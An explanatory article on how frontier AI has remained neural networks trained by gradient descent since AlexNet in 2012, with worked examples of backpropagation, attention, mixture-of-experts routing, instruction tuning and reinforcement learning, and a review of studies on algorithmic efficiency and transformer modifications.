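# Neural networks trained by gradient descent since 2012: what has stayed the same in frontier AI, what has changed, and which safety research carries over

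## At what level has frontier AI design stayed the same since 2012?

As far as outsiders can tell, every frontier system since 2012, meaning the most capable AI of its time, has been a neural network trained by gradient descent. Such a network is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, which a computer repeatedly adjusts in whatever direction lowers a measured error. The landmark system of 2012 sorted photographs into a thousand categories, while the systems of 2026 write software, answer expert science questions and carry out long tasks with tools. In between, developers changed the internal layout, the training data and the order of the training stages several times. "A neural network trained by gradient descent" is the stable level of description, because a more detailed one would not fit every system since 2012 and a vaguer one would also cover many things that are not frontier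 AI.

Much safety research concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, and it is useful only if it still fits the systems people eventually build. A method that relies on a particular architecture may become useless when engineers change the architecture, while a method that relies only on gradient descent would still apply. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" for the loss of value in work done too far ahead. Anyone planning such work has to guess which features of today's systems will last, and the obvious place to start is with the features that have lasted since 2012.

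### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels and outputs a score for each label it can give. The network has layers of small units called neurons between its inputs and outputs. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation. The activation is often as simple as max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Developers choose the layout and the activation, but training sets the weights, which are the network's parameters.

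Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2022), in *Ten Years after ImageNet*, put this in symbols. Slightly adapted, with x for the inputs, W₁, W₂ and so on for the table of weights in each layer, and σ for the activation, a network of N layers computes:

h₁ = σ(W₁x), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁), …, y = σ(W_N h_{N−1})

The activation is simple, but without it the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying by one table of weights and then by another gives the same result as multiplying by a single table.

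Training needs a number for how wrong the network is. That number is the loss. On one example it might be the squared difference between the output and the right answer, and on a training set of n examples it is the average:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ loss on example i, given the weights w

Developers want to lower the network's average error over every case it will ever be given. Nobody has all those cases, as Chawla and colleagues point out, so training lowers the error on the available examples.

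Gradient descent lowers the loss in small, repeated steps. For each weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. These rates of change, or slopes, together form the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats the process. The size of each step is the slope multiplied by a small constant called the learning rate.

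This example shows one full training step in a network with two parameters. The network has one input x, one hidden neuron h = max(0, w₁·x) and an output y = w₂·h. The parameters start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, and the right answer for the input x = 2 is 2.

- Run the network forward. The hidden neuron gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the output is 3 × 1 = 3. The squared error is (3 − 2)² = 1.
- Work backward from the error. The loss rises by 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 for each unit of y. Since y rises by h = 1 for each unit of w₂, the slope for w₂ is 2 × 1 = 2. Since y rises by w₂ = 3 for each unit of h, the slope for h is 2 × 3 = 6, and since h rises by x = 2 for each unit of w₁, the slope for w₁ is 6 × 2 = 12.
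- Update, with a learning rate of 0.01. The new w₂ is 3 − 0.02 = 2.98, and the new w₁ is 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38.

Run forward again, the network gives about 2.26 where it gave 3 before, and the loss has dropped from 1 to about 0.07.

The backward part is backpropagation. It starts with the error at the output and moves down through the layers, using each slope to compute the next, as it used the 2 to get the 6 and the 6 to get the 12. One backward sweep therefore gives the slope for every weight in the network, however many there are. The crude alternative is to nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network, which would take one run per weight.

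Too large a step can stop the network from learning. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the same starting point, w₁ falls to −0.7, the hidden neuron outputs zero, and the loss rises to 4. Nothing now passes through that neuron, so both slopes are zero and further training on this example can't change the weights. Real training runs have more ways to recover than a network with one neuron, but their engineers still spend a lot of effort on the same kind of problem. Real runs also usually compute the gradient for each step on a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

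### Four levels of description

How much has stayed fixed depends on how much detail a description includes, which is its level of abstraction. The more a description leaves out, the more systems it covers. Four levels are enough for the purpose:

1. A system produced by optimising against a measure. Some process changed the system so as to improve a score. The description includes neither what the system consists of nor how the process worked.
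2. A neural network trained by gradient descent, the stable level.
3. The architecture and the training recipe. The architecture is how the layers are arranged and connected. The recipe is the sequence of data, objectives and training stages that turns an untrained network into a finished system. These two sit side by side, because engineers can put an old architecture through a new recipe or the other way round.
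4. The individual model: one particular set of parameter values, from one training run.

Comparing two systems built fourteen years apart shows where the continuity ends. AlexNet, built by a University of Toronto team, won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognising objects in photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes its design in enough detail for others to rebuild it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company's engineers built it.

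AlexNet and DeepSeek's network were both optimised against a measure. For AlexNet, the measure was the probability that the network gave to the correct label, averaged over 1.2 million labelled photographs. DeepSeek's engineers first scored their network on how well it predicted the next piece of text, and later rewarded it for good answers. But the methods that AlexNet beat also fit this description. The best entry in the 2010 contest averaged the predictions of six models, which were also fitted to data by optimisation. The description is too general to support much research, since it doesn't explain how the systems work inside.

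The level of design that has stayed the same also covers how both systems update their weights, though this is less obvious. AlexNet's developers computed the average gradient over 128 images at each step. They added momentum, which carries nine-tenths of the previous step into the next one, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly each time. DeepSeek's engineers use an update rule called Muon for most of the network. Muon also adds the gradient of the loss to a running total of past gradients. It then reshapes the result, one table of weights at a time, so that the step is about equally large in every direction in which the table can act.

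Muon's steps no longer point straight down the slope, so it is debatable whether Muon counts as gradient descent, but the steps still go downhill. The gradient for one table of weights can be written as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where Σ holds the strength of the slope in each direction. Without momentum, Muon steps along −UVᵀ. The overlap between UVᵀ and the gradient is the sum of the entries of Σ, which is positive unless the gradient is zero, so a small enough step lowers the loss. The reinforcement learning stages fit the description a bit more loosely. The slope of a reward for a finished answer can't be traced back through the network directly, so the weights move along an estimated gradient. The method samples answers, scores them, and raises the probability of the answers that scored well.

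One level further down, the two descriptions part. A token, in the table, is a word or a piece of a word.

| | AlexNet (2012) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One photograph in, one of 1,000 labels out | Up to a million tokens of text in, the next token out |
| Parameters | 60 million, all in use for every image | 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion in use for each token |
| Architecture | 8 layers: five convolutional, three fully connected | 61 transformer layers, each with a mixture of experts |
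| Training data | 1.2 million photographs with human labels, about 90 passes | 33 trillion tokens of text and code |
| Examples per step | 128 images | Up to 94.4 million tokens |
| Training stages | One | Text prediction, then example-based fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for separate specialists, then merging the specialists into one model |

Few of the specific components have stayed the same. In a convolutional layer, each neuron looks at a small patch of the image and the same weights are applied across the whole picture, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A transformer doesn't make this assumption, and instead lets each token draw on the others, with learned weightings for which ones are relevant. Components can change even from one model generation to the next. Between V3 and V4, DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism, the connections that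 carry signals past each layer, and the update rule.

The recipes differ a little less than the table makes it look. The AlexNet team trained the networks in its main experiments on labelled images alone, but the entry that won the contest averaged seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images and then fine-tuned on the contest's own categories. Every later recipe roughly follows this order of general training first and specific training second. Krizhevsky and colleagues also wrote that they expected pretraining without labels to help, but left it out to keep their experiments simple. Like AlexNet's recipe, Muon's in 2026 includes momentum and weight decay, and training on text normally uses AlexNet's formula for the loss, with the next token in place of the label.

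AlexNet and a current frontier model do not share a single parameter, so they have nothing in common at the level of the individual model. But a finding about one model can hold at a higher level. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards that exchanged data only at certain layers. In every training run, whatever the random starting weights, the first-layer detectors on one card came out mostly indifferent to colour and those on the other mostly specific to colour, though the cards sometimes swapped roles. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" attributes this to the restricted connections between the cards, so there is no reason to expect it in a network without that split. The finding is therefore about the architecture, not about one model or neural networks in general. Other findings, including those about safety, can reasonably be classified the same way, by checking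 whether they recur across fresh training runs and then across designs.

### A 1989 network, rebuilt in 2022

The level at which the design has stayed the same is much older than AlexNet. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy believes this was the earliest practical application of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation. In 2022 he rebuilt the network in modern software, then changed it step by step to see how much the intervening 33 years of research would have helped its makers.

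The 1989 network was tiny by current standards, with 9,760 parameters and a training set of 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes over the data, which ran for three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original network got 102 of 2,007 test digits wrong (5.0%), and the rebuilt one got 82 wrong (4.09%).

The rebuild is approximate. Karpathy believes that the original images are lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, to make his training and test sets. He had to guess the scaling of the starting weights and part of the wiring, which the 1989 authors chose not to describe. He also used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the original variant of Newton's method, because the 1989 authors had remarked that the variant was not much faster. The useful comparison is therefore between his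 own runs. Each row of this table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Passes over the data | Test errors (of 2,007) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| Loss based on the probability of the correct digit, in place of squared error | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
| A newer update rule (AdamW), with a little weight decay | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
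| Dropout (switching off a random quarter of one layer's inputs during training) and max(0, z) activations | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |

With the new loss, the network made no errors on its training images but did slightly worse on the test images, because it had memorised the training set. Most of the later gain came from shifting the training images and adding dropout, which both reduce memorisation. Karpathy tested the new activation by itself, found no substantial benefit, and credited dropout. Together, the changes cut errors by about 60%. Training took nearly four times as long, which would have been almost twelve days on the 1989 workstation, but the trained network ran no slower than before.

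He then tried more data. With 50,000 training images and 100 passes, the original 1989 design made 54 errors. With the modern changes as well, it made 24. About seven times the data therefore removed roughly a third of the errors without any change to the design, although the longer run also showed the network some thirty times as many images in total. At that rate, training would have taken the 1989 workstation about three months. Other modern ideas did not help at this scale. A miniature transformer for images, matched to the old network in size and computation, did worse than the convolutional design, though transformers dominate at larger scales. At the finer levels of design, then, which architecture works best can depend on the size of the network.

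Karpathy concluded that little had changed on the "macro level" in 33 years. Researchers still build networks out of layers of neurons and train all the layers together with backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent, but on a vastly larger scale. In a follow-up note, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* (2022), he made the same point about AlexNet, whose architecture and training algorithm LeCun would have recognised at once in 1989. He also predicted that, if the lessons hold, the networks of 2055 will be basically the same as those of 2022, and perhaps ten million times bigger.

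The rebuild is good evidence that the method is old and that much of the later improvement came from scale and details. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Karpathy picked a network whose approach turned out to succeed. Someone who had rebuilt one of the rival methods of 1989 would have found far less continuity with the present, and few people in 1989 could have told which method would succeed. The forecast for 2055 rests on an assumption he stated, which a case study of one digit recogniser cannot test.

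### What changed in 2012

The method predates 2012. The earliest neural networks date from the 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only an input layer and an output layer could perform only very basic functions, and most researchers gave up on the approach. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known, showing how to train networks with more layers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), computers did not become powerful enough to make good use of the discovery until 26 years later, in 2012.

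During that wait, neural networks were one approach among several, and not a favoured one. Chawla and colleagues note that convolutional networks lost ground to methods with a firmer theoretical basis, such as support vector machines. According to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, computer vision researchers mostly designed by hand the features a program would look for, and treated the learning algorithm almost as an afterthought. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

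In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's entry left the correct label out of its five best guesses on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, so much of the lead did not depend on averaging the predictions of several networks. The vision field switched to deep neural networks over the next year or two. The year 2012 marks the start of that switch in vision, and other parts of AI made it at different times.

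The usual explanation for the timing is data and computing power. ImageNet supplied over a million labelled photographs, and graphics processors made it practical to train on them. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two consumer cards. Its developers gave most weight to the labelled data, and particularly credited Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, who had assembled it. Karpathy also credits the engineers who improved chips and hard drives, and those who built the image search and crowd-work platform that the ImageNet team used to find and check its labels. New techniques played some part as well. The textbook chapter lists good starting weights, improved variants of stochastic gradient descent and better activations among the things still missing in the 1990s. In all these accounts, the stable level itself was already in place.

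This history should temper confidence in the stable level as a guide. Neural networks trained by gradient descent, a description that would later fit every frontier system, were known but out of fashion for more than two decades. A safety researcher who surveyed the strongest vision programs of 2005 would have had little reason to focus on them. In 2017 a writer in MIT Technology Review still wondered whether researchers had already got nearly all they could out of backpropagation. Nine years later, DeepSeek's engineers were using it to train a network with about 27,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet, and the loss would still suddenly spike during training. They found two fixes that worked, but wrote that there was still no full theoretical understanding of why they did.

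### What outsiders know about closed models

AlexNet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are convenient examples because their developers described them. The strongest models of 2026 are closed, meaning that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to them but keep the parameters private and disclose little about the architecture, size or training data. Claims about how those models work rest on what the companies choose to state and what open-weight developers report about models of similar ability.

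Open models are fairly close to closed ones in ability. *DeepSeek-V4* gives its developers' estimate that the model is about three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the developers of another open family, reports that one of their models beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of tool use and two versions on a test of banking tasks. It also reports that closed models scored substantially higher on expert-level science.

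It would be surprising if a closed laboratory had replaced gradient descent and its models were only a few months ahead of models trained with it, so these comparisons support the claim that closed models also share the basic design that has stayed the same since 2012. They are much weaker evidence about the finer details of design. Two models can score alike with different attention mechanisms or training stages, and the gap in expert science could come from an unpublished design feature or from more computing power. Open developers can also train on text that closed models produced, which would narrow the gap in scores regardless of design.

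Reports on open-weight models also have gaps. DeepSeek's engineers publish the number of layers, the update rule and the learning rates, but describe the 33 trillion training tokens only by broad categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. Outsiders in 2026 can therefore reconstruct the architecture of a near-frontier model in detail and its training recipe in outline, but almost none of its data. The AlexNet team, by contrast, used a data set that other researchers could obtain and released its code for running the training operations on graphics cards.

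## What has changed beneath that level?

Andrej Karpathy found little change on the "macro level" between 1989 and 2022, but he also describes several "seismic shifts" in AI that suddenly made the whole field look different. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he had lived through two or three of them. First, researchers trained a separate network for each task. Then they made an early push to build agents, mostly by reinforcement learning on games, which he now considers a misstep. The third shift was to large language models. These shifts are consistent with his finding about the macro level because they all took place in the architecture or the training recipe.

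### Convolutional and recurrent networks

A convolutional network finds patterns with small tables of weights called filters. To compute one output, it multiplies each weight in a filter by the corresponding pixel value in a patch of the image and adds up the products. Repeating this across the image yields a new picture that is bright wherever a patch resembled the filter. The next layer applies its own filters to the new pictures, so units a few layers up respond to combinations of edges and colours.

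Reusing the filter across the image made larger networks practical. A neuron connected to every pixel of a colour image 224 pixels square needs 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 weights, and it learns to detect an edge in only one place. An 11-by-11 filter needs 363 weights and works anywhere in the image. Layers, activations and backpropagation stayed the same. The most important later addition was the residual connection, introduced in 2015, which adds a block's input to its output. The block then only has to learn a correction to its input, and slopes pass back through the addition without shrinking. This let engineers go from about 20 layers to more than 100.

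Sentences vary in length, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so language researchers turned to recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary h, a list of numbers that it updates at each step t from the new token x:

h_t = σ(W·x_t + U·h_{t−1})

The weights W and U are the same at every step, much as a filter is the same at every position in an image. Training runs backpropagation through the steps in reverse, which multiplies the slope by roughly the same factor at each step. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the slope is left after 100 tokens, and if it is 1.1, the slope grows nearly 14,000-fold. Either way, the network learns little from distant words.

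Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network, or LSTM, from 1997, largely fixed this with a second store, the cell c:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

Here g_t is candidate new content, and the gates f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that small layers compute from the current token and the summary. The gate f_t sets how much of the old cell is kept. If f_t is 0.99 at every step, 37% of the old cell is left after 100 tokens. By about 2016 the LSTM was the standard network for machine translation and speech recognition.

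Two limits remained. The network couldn't process token 100 before token 99, so a chip that could do thousands of multiplications at once was mostly idle. The network also had to fit everything it kept from the earlier text into a summary of fixed size.

### Transformers

Google researchers removed both limits in 2017 with the transformer. They dropped recurrence and kept attention, a mechanism that translation researchers had already added to recurrent networks. Three tables of learned weights turn each token's list of numbers into a query, a key and a value. The query and the keys determine how much each token matters to the current one, and the values are what the network then mixes together. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and with d as the length of each key, the formula is:

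Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

One example is the word "it" in "the cat slept because it was tired". To keep the sums short, we use only the tokens "cat", "slept" and "it", with d = 4. We assume training has produced the query (1, 1, 0, 2) for "it", and the keys (2, 0, 1, 1) for "cat", (0, 2, 1, 0) for "slept" and (0, 0, 1, 0) for "it".

- Multiply the query by each key, entry by entry, and add up. The scores are 4, 2 and 0.
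- Divide by √4. The scores are now 2, 1 and 0.
- Apply softmax, which raises e to each score and divides by the total. The weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and they add up to 1.
- Mix the values in these proportions. If they are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2), the result is (6.83, 2.63), which comes mostly from "cat".

Without the division, the weights would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. With longer keys, the raw scores get larger, so softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token and the slopes for the others almost vanish.

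A transformer layer runs several such computations in parallel, each with its own weights. It then passes each token separately through a small ordinary network, the feedforward block. Residual connections, borrowed from image networks, carry the signal past both steps. A weighted sum ignores word order, so the network also needs information about each token's position. A model that generates text also has to block attention to later tokens.

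Information can now pass between any two tokens in one step, and in training the network can process a whole text at once. But every token needs a score for every token it can attend to, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes up to a million scores per attention computation, and a text of a million tokens takes up to a trillion.

### Pretraining at large scale

From 2018, the biggest changes were in how networks were trained. Pretraining on text needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. At each position, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69. A page of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 predictions, and engineers can run backpropagation on all of them together.

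This removed the need for a new labelled data set, and often a new network, for every task. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could take on many tasks after a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Karpathy explains this by saying that next-token prediction does two separate things to a network: it stores knowledge, and it builds internal procedures that can pick up a pattern from the text in front of it. He suspects that the stored knowledge gets in the way because models rely on it too much. He also calls it a "hazy recollection", and an example from Patel supports that description. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of storage per token.

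Developers also had to decide how to divide a growing amount of computation between larger networks and more training text. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling formulas, known as the Kaplan laws after the paper's first author, a hundredfold increase in computation should go mostly into size, with about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow equally, by ten times each. Later researchers traced the error in the Kaplan laws to small test networks, a miscount of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

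### Instruction tuning with human feedback

A pretrained model continues text. If the prompt is a question, a likely continuation is another question, as on an exam paper. Instruction tuning, which reached the public with ChatGPT in 2022, starts from the pretrained weights and adds two or three further stages:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss.
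2. The model produces several answers to each request, and people mark which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that the probability of preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). With scores of 2 and 1, that is 0.73.
3. The model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the ones that scored well. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how much it can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

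The technique draws heavily on safety research into learning from human preferences. It did not change the architecture and changed the weights comparatively little, but the finished system behaved quite differently. It also broadened the target of training, because a base model's loss depends only on text that people had already written, while the reward in the third stage depends on the model's own output.

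### Mixture of experts

An ordinary transformer uses every parameter to process every token, so doubling the parameters doubles the computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model can add parameters without a proportional increase in computation. It keeps the attention step but splits the feedforward block into many parallel blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token.

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, is a good example from late 2026. The released version has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token, according to the documentation of Mistral (2026). For the October preview, Mistral had given 49 billion. Each mixture layer has 128 experts. Four of them work on a given token along with one shared expert, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) relays from the model card. In the usual design, routing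 then goes like this:

1. The token's list of numbers arrives from the attention step. A small table of learned weights, the router, turns it into 128 scores, one for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the four highest scores and ignores the other 124 experts. Suppose the four scores are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5.
3. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10.
4. The four chosen experts each process the token. The layer adds up their outputs in these proportions, adds the output of the shared expert, and passes the sum on.

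There are over ten million ways to choose four experts out of 128, and the choice can differ at every layer. Selecting the top four is a hard cut-off that provides no gradient, but gradient descent can still train the router because the weights in step 3 depend smoothly on the scores. Engineers also have to balance the load across experts, because an expert that the router rarely picks gets little training and so continues to be picked rarely.

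The approach lets a model's total size grow faster than the compute needed to run it. Mistral's previous large model, from December 2025, had 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion active per token (Mistral, 2025). Mistral Large 4, released less than a year later, has 56% more parameters in total but 27% more active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 4 and NVIDIA's largest Nemotron range from 550 billion to 1.6 trillion total parameters, yet all three have between 49 and 55 billion active per token.

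### Reasoning models

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, which limits how long a calculation it can do if it has to answer straight away. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation to work with. Earlier models did this to some extent when prompted, but they had learned to do it by imitating people. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

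Karpathy described the procedure to Patel with a maths problem. The model makes perhaps a hundred attempts, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Suppose that three are right. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three attempts. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the weights move along

(R − b) × the gradient of ln(probability of the attempt)

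where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the average reward. With three successes in a hundred, b is 0.03, so each right attempt pushes with a strength of 0.97 and each wrong one with −0.03.

Karpathy thinks this kind of reinforcement learning is "terrible", though everything before it was worse. If an attempt takes two wrong turns and then reaches the answer, training rewards the wrong turns too, and it grades what may be thousands of tokens with a single bit of information at the end. It works anyway because the model can make a very large number of attempts. The method closely resembles the third stage of instruction tuning, with an answer checker in place of the reward model, and it still starts from a pretrained network. Karpathy's early work at OpenAI shows why pretraining should come first. He tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse,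 without a language model underneath, and random actions so rarely earned a reward that the agents had almost nothing to learn from.

### Hybrid attention and long-running agents in 2026

Checkable problems have since come to include long tasks with tools. An agent here is a language model run in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs it, and the result is added to the model's text before the model writes the next command. A task of several hours can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at that length attention starts to require a problematic amount of computation.

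Linear attention avoids the growing number of scores by dropping the softmax. In the example with the cat, the raw scores were 4, 2 and 0. Mixing the values in those proportions gives 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (0, 10) + 0 × (2, 2) = (40, 20), up to a rescaling. The model can get the same result by multiplying each key by its value as the token arrives, adding the products into one 4-by-2 table, and then multiplying that table once by the query for "it". The table has eight entries whether the text has three tokens or three million, so the computation per token stays constant. But a table of fixed size can't store every token's details separately, so old details blur.

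Linear attention keeps a running summary that it updates at each token, as a recurrent network does. Most engineers who use it in large models combine it with ordinary softmax attention. Solar Open 2, a Korean mixture-of-experts model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, has three linear-attention layers for each softmax layer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the model's memory and computation at about a quarter of an all-softmax design's at context lengths of up to a million tokens, roughly as expected when only one layer in four uses softmax attention. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) similarly combines attention with Mamba, another kind of layer with a fixed-size running state. NVIDIA reports up to about six times the output speed of comparable public models at equal accuracy, but this is the developer's own comparison, and the speedup also reflects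 several other changes.

The recipes have converged too. Solar's developers trained twelve specialist models for different domains, then merged them into one by on-policy distillation. The combined model writes an answer, the relevant specialist gives its probabilities for each token of that answer, and training shifts the combined model's probabilities toward the specialist's. NVIDIA's engineers used on-policy distillation after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's V4 recipe also merges specialists. Solar's reinforcement learning on conversations with tools, coding and office work ran asynchronously, so training didn't have to wait for the slowest task to finish.

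Reinforcement learning has also taken a growing share of the computing power used for training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its presentation showed about as much computing power going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining, though the chart is the company's own and a rough guide at best. DeepSeek's switch from the older Adam family of update rules to Muon is a smaller change than the others here.

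### How much more efficient did training become?

Researchers often sum up such changes in one number, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computation needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a reduction of roughly 22,000-fold in total. In other areas of computing, better algorithms have often had the same effect as doubling the available computation every one to two years. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, would have given about a 32-fold gain over ten years.

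Forecasters use these numbers directly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites the eight-month figure and treats a halving about once a year as typical across AI tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use a threefold gain per year and cite a newer estimate of sixfold. They base the threefold figure partly on the AlexNet comparison, although a 44-fold gain over seven years is only about 1.7-fold per year.

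Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They trained small transformers and changed one component at a time: the activation, the normalisation (which keeps values inside the network in a steady range), the encoding of word positions, the learning-rate schedule and the update rule. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances from the literature for better data, better division of text into tokens and mixture of experts, the total stayed under 100-fold.

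Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains by looking at how they change with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the computation of a modern transformer to reach a fairly poor level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended the trend to the budgets of 2023, and the gains divide as follows. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply, and the last two are calculated from the same figures.

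| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla split of parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it could come from data selection, tokenisation, many small innovations, or error in their own extrapolation.

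The extrapolation is the weak point. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards, and far less work has gone into tuning LSTMs at scale than into tuning transformers. The ranking is fairly robust, since varying the gap between the two trends by 25% either way still left the first two changes with most of the total, but the 352 figure could be well off. The experiments also didn't cover data and left out innovations after 2023.

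When an efficiency gain depends on scale, the same models can have different, equally correct rates of progress depending on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers of growing size improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. They stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of the same size, so their yearly improvement relative to that baseline is zero.

Genewein and colleagues instead give more credit to many small improvements that add up than to breakthroughs like the transformer. That is plausible for image recognition, because the 44-fold gain came before transformers had spread to vision. For language models up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they trained the competing designs under matched conditions.

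*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding that algorithmic gains have favoured large scale, and offers an extreme model of it, C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training computation. If T is 10 and A is already 100, doubling A has no effect until T exceeds 100. The paper also gives another possible explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because budgets were growing. If so, the record is weaker evidence of what they would find if budgets stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow in that case, but data from a period of constant growth can't settle whether it would.

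### Do published improvements to the transformer hold up?

The small contribution of individual components fits with an earlier test. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why engineers still used something close to the original transformer after years of proposed improvements, while convolutional networks had kept changing. They rebuilt more than 40 modifications in one codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline, holding either parameter count or computation roughly fixed. They trained each version on web text and then on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and separately on English-to-German translation.

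Most modifications made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mostly small changes to activations and normalisation, changes that added parameters or made the network slower, or ideas that came from the same codebase as the test. That last group suggests that some published gains come from details of implementation. Faulty copies could explain why so many modifications didn't help, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. Too little tuning could also explain it, but when the team tried 25 configurations of one modified design, most still fell short of the baseline.

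Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications on networks of 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each network on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and trained the baseline three times from different random starts to see how much scores vary by chance. Six modifications looked better than the baseline, six looked worse and seven made no clear difference. Only two improvements remained after correction for the likelihood that some of the 19 comparisons would look good by luck. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

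The remaining survivor, Softpick, subtracts 1/n from each of the n attention weights and replaces negative results with zero. In the example with the cat, it would turn the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 into 0.332, 0 and 0. It raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. One failed change, replacing softmax with a function that treats each attention score separately, lowered the average by 16 percentage points, although the network's loss on text prediction was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's.

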